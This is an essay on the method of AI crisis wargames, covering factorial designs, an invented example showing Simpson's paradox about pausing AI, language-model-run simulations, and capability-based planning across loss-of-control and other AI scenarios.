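| Trend in the games | What the designers or facilitators supplied | What the players supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Global stability falls | Harms written in advance, which lower the score unless somebody deals with them | Too little effort to deal with them, and hostile acts |
| Losing chip supplies slows AI but doesn't stop it | The facilitator's ruling on how much research slows | The decision to cut off supplies |
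| China's government and its tech company act as one | A team for each | Nearly everything: they sat together and planned together without instructions |
| A Republican president who follows a Democrat breaks with earlier agreements | An election every two turns, decided partly by dice | How the new president behaves, which varied a great deal |
| At least one team champions AI safety | Safety research in the technology tree, and a reward for soft power | The decision to take on that role |

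The clearest emergent finding in the table is that the Chinese teams worked as one, since nobody told them to. Yet most players were from Europe and the United States, so this finding shows how they imagine China, and real Chinese companies may be less obedient. The behaviour of Republican presidents has a similar problem, as the facilitators found that even American players had difficulty switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

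The designers' own table can't replace the tests, because a trend with no mechanic listed may still have come from the rules. The table lists no mechanic for the trend that nationalising AI companies is acceptable in China but not in the West, yet the example beside it mentions the extra check that American attempts have to pass.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many limitations, including that the three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic background and that the players were mostly young, educated and well off. They would like other teams to build and run their own games so that everyone can compare results. Their limitations section doesn't discuss how the victory conditions or the last turn might affect players, though these matter more for the finding about delay than the facilitators' backgrounds do.

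### A two-by-two example

Changing two premises at once shows whether the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose a designer runs an invented game 40 times, ten for each combination of takeoff speed and alignment, and humans lose this often:

| | Misaligned AI | Aligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Slow takeoff | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

With a fast takeoff, misalignment raises the loss rate from 20% to 90%, or by 70 percentage points. With a slow takeoff, it raises the rate from 10% to 50%, or by 40 points. The average effect of alignment is therefore

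(70 + 40) / 2 = 55 points

A fast takeoff adds 40 points when the AI is misaligned and 10 when it is aligned, so the average effect of speed is

(40 + 10) / 2 = 25 points

Alignment matters about twice as much as speed in this game. But speed matters four times as much when the AI is misaligned as when it is aligned, so its average effect of 25 describes neither case well. The figures also depend on what the designer meant by "slow". If the slow takeoff lasted ten years instead of three, players would have more time to respond, and speed would probably have a larger effect.

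Ten runs per cell are also too few to give precise estimates. The margin of error on each average is about 24 points either way, so the true effect of speed could be close to zero. The margin on the difference between 70 and 40 is about 48 points. To distinguish that difference from chance, the designer would need at least 26 runs per cell, or 104 in all, more than twice the 43 reported games of Intelligence Rising.

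Now suppose the designer wants to know whether it helps if the US team pauses AI development. The same 40 runs could look like this:

| Premises | Humans lose after a pause | Humans lose without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, misaligned AI | 7 of 8 (88%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Fast takeoff, aligned AI | 0 of 2 (0%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Slow takeoff, misaligned AI | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
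| Slow takeoff, aligned AI | 0 of 1 (0%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| All runs | 9 of 17 (53%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

In every row, humans lose less often after a pause, but over all 40 runs they lose more often after one. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurs here because groups mostly paused when the AI was behaving badly, and they were likely to lose those runs anyway. For the same reason, people who have emergency surgery die more often than people who don't, even if the surgery saves lives. A report that gave only the total could mislead readers into thinking that pausing is dangerous.

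A designer should therefore compare groups that paused with groups that didn't under the same premises. Pausing lowers the loss rate by about 23 points on average across the four rows. Some rows have only one or two runs, so the figure is rough even as an example.

The groups in each row still chose for themselves whether to pause. Cautious groups might pause more often and also guard their labs better, so the better security, rather than the pause, could explain their results. To separate the two effects, the designer could toss a coin before each run to decide whether the US president has the legal power to order a pause.

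### Too many combinations

Few designers would be satisfied with two premises. They might want to vary the timeline, takeoff speed, the odds of misalignment, the ease of theft and the size of the leader's head start, with a low, middle and high value for each. That makes

3⁵ = 243 combinations

Ten runs of each would take 2,430 games. Intelligence Rising's three facilitators ran about 11 a year, so they would need more than two centuries.

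Varying one premise at a time takes far fewer games. One base game and ten variations, with ten runs of each, come to 110 games. But this method can miss the worst cases. In the two-by-two example, a designer who started with a slow takeoff and an aligned AI would find that a fast takeoff alone adds one loss in ten and misalignment alone adds four. Adding these to the base game's one loss in ten suggests six losses in ten when both change, but the actual figure was nine.

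Alternatively, the designer can set the premises at random, rolling a die for each one before every run. Each run then provides information about all five premises, and in 45 runs each value of each premise comes up about 15 times. When comparing two values with 15 runs each, only differences of roughly 36 percentage points or more would stand out from chance, which is enough to find a premise that dominates the game.

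Random draws are also a good way to look for robust results. If nearly every US team wastes a turn finding out who can shut down a data centre, whatever premises about timelines and theft were drawn, none of the five randomly drawn premises can explain it, though a premise that was the same in every game still could.

This method is poor at finding disasters that need an exact combination, since any one of the 243 combinations has only a 17% chance of coming up in 45 runs. Some draws will also make no sense, such as a nine-month takeoff in a game with two-year turns. The designer has to exclude these in advance, because excluding them after seeing the results would let the designer's expectations influence the findings again.

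A designer can also deliberately choose a few combinations of premises, as the CSIS team did for Taiwan. This works best when people roughly agree about which premises matter and what values are plausible for them, but they often don't agree about this for AI.

### What computer-run games add

A computer can play far more games than people can. In Hogan and Brennen's work, a language model played an exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute on an ordinary graphics card, while a small group of people would need at least twenty minutes. At one minute each, 2,430 games would take less than two days.

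A simulated conflict between two invented countries is a simple example of changing one premise at a time, in this case whether each leader is willing to fight. Out of 20 runs for each pairing, war broke out in 1 when both leaders were peaceful, 4 when one was willing to fight, and 14 when both were. The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be chance, but the difference between 4 and 14 is hard to explain that way. So war in this game seems to depend mainly on both leaders being willing to fight, which a single run of each pairing could not have shown.

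More runs reduce the effect of chance, but a language model's hidden assumptions, such as how readily leaders escalate, affect the ten-thousandth run as much as the first. The game's format also matters. Hogan and Brennen note that an earlier study, in which models chose from prewritten options, found that the models did not adequately take players' backgrounds into account. In Hogan and Brennen's own open-ended game, the leaders' personalities clearly made a difference.

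Researchers can check models against people by giving both the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in a wargame, and Matlin and colleagues list brittle reasoning and broken rules among the problems found in such early experiments. Those models are now long out of date. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six much newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the same background reading and action menus that American students had received in four geopolitical simulations. Such comparisons can show where a model chooses differently from students, but not whether it chooses as a president would. There is also no record of presidents handling a superintelligence to compare it with.

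Wargames with people are more realistic than methods such as surveys for several reasons, according to research discussed by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. Players find the games immersive, and experienced officials resemble real decision-makers more than typical survey samples do. Players also react to each other and face the consequences of their own decisions. A language model can react to other players, but it isn't an official and has no career or country at stake.

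Some researchers avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses language models to test how features that international relations theorists consider important, such as uncertainty about an opponent, affect conflict. Its main aim is not to show that models behave as people or states do. It also examines the models' private reasoning, which human players rarely write down. However, a model's stated reasons, like a person's, may not be what produced its choice.

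Computers are probably most useful for deciding what people should play. A designer could run all 243 combinations by computer, find the few where a small change in a premise reverses the ending, and spend the budget for human games on those. If people behave like the models in those cases, the designer has some reason to trust the other computer results. Otherwise, the designer has learned where the models go wrong before anyone relied on them.

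RAND has combined the two in the opposite order. As Bartels describes it, a team built a mathematical model of conflict in space to find out what helps deterrence. Programming it to examine thousands of cases would be expensive, so the team first had experts play a short manual game to check that the model reflected how people behave. Davis (2022), in *An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis*, describes a related "model-game-model" approach, in which analysts build a model, test and improve it with a game, and then return to the model.

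Combining a model with human players is better than relying on either alone. The model can cover many premises, while the players supply behaviour that modellers would otherwise have to assume. In an AI crisis game, the model's assumption about how quickly AI improves would still need evidence from AI research.

### Using a result without forgetting its premises

A report can state a finding and its premises in the same sentence. "No team delayed its AI" reads as a general claim about how people behave. A conditional version would be "In a four-turn game with victory conditions, where teams often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, no team delayed it because of imminent safety concerns." This version is clumsy, but it shows readers which assumptions to question.

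The write-up should also include the number of runs, but not as a probability. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* warns that a wargame isn't the best method for getting a numerical answer. For example, the 17 losses in 40 runs of the invented two-by-two game depend on the designer's decision to play each combination ten times.

Governments have to act before anyone knows which premises are true. Suppose policy A lowers the chance of losing by 30 percentage points if takeoff is fast and the AI is misaligned, but raises it by 10 points otherwise. Policy B lowers it by 5 points in every case. Policy A is better on average only if the chance of a fast takeoff with a misaligned AI is above 37.5%. A government that doesn't know whether that chance is 10% or 60% has a good reason to choose B.

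RAND's Robot Insurgency produced "no-regret" options, such as better cyber defences for critical infrastructure. These resemble policy B, but participants judged them robust to only one premise, the attacker's identity. Smith and colleagues say they need many more runs before they can judge which policies are best.

Few measures carry no risk of regret. Participants expected their emergency actions to have large social and economic side effects. In two of the runs, discussion of building shutdown switches into networked products raised concerns about security and civil rights. For example, a hacker could use a switch built to let the government stop every delivery robot in Los Angeles.

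In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose a method for finding such options. They point out that pandemic influenza topped Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. This was roughly the right kind of disaster, but the preparations didn't anticipate a disease that spreads from people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. Mengesha and colleagues would instead ask which abilities a government needs across many different crises.

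Their method has three steps. They first collect scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Each class has three yes-or-no premises, and they look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the premises are whether a few actors or many have the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has been improving itself. Collecting scenarios this way guards against a bias they found in the 15 American planning scenarios of the 2000s, 12 of which were about terrorism.

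They then rate each government capability against each scenario, asking whether it applies, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from one to three. Finally, they use a decision rule to turn the ratings into priorities. Under the no-regret rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it applies, scores at least two for effectiveness and scores no more than two for side effects. Other rules cover only the worst cases, or only capabilities that have no substitute.

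In a pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that holds up, a government could start on both before it has settled how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, more than any other capability. A government that invested only in no-regret options such as coordination, which helps a little in nearly every scenario, could therefore lack what it needs most in the worst crisis, because containment helps a lot in some cases.

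The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings of each, and Mengesha and colleagues treat the ranking as tentative. The method also builds in assumptions, because the team chose the classes and the yes-or-no questions. They acknowledge that another team would have produced a different set of possible futures. Most of their scenarios fit an AI takeoff better than slow AI development. Giving every scenario equal weight doesn't remove this bias, because the kinds of future with the most scenarios in the library still have the most influence.

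The ratings are informed guesses where no government has used the capability, and crisis games could improve some of them. To rate a back channel to Beijing, designers could run an alternative conditions game in which half the groups have a tested channel and half have only a telephone number. They would need separate American and Chinese teams, since a channel is of little use unless someone can respond. If the groups with the channel did no better in either a fast or a slow takeoff, the government could put its effort into something else.
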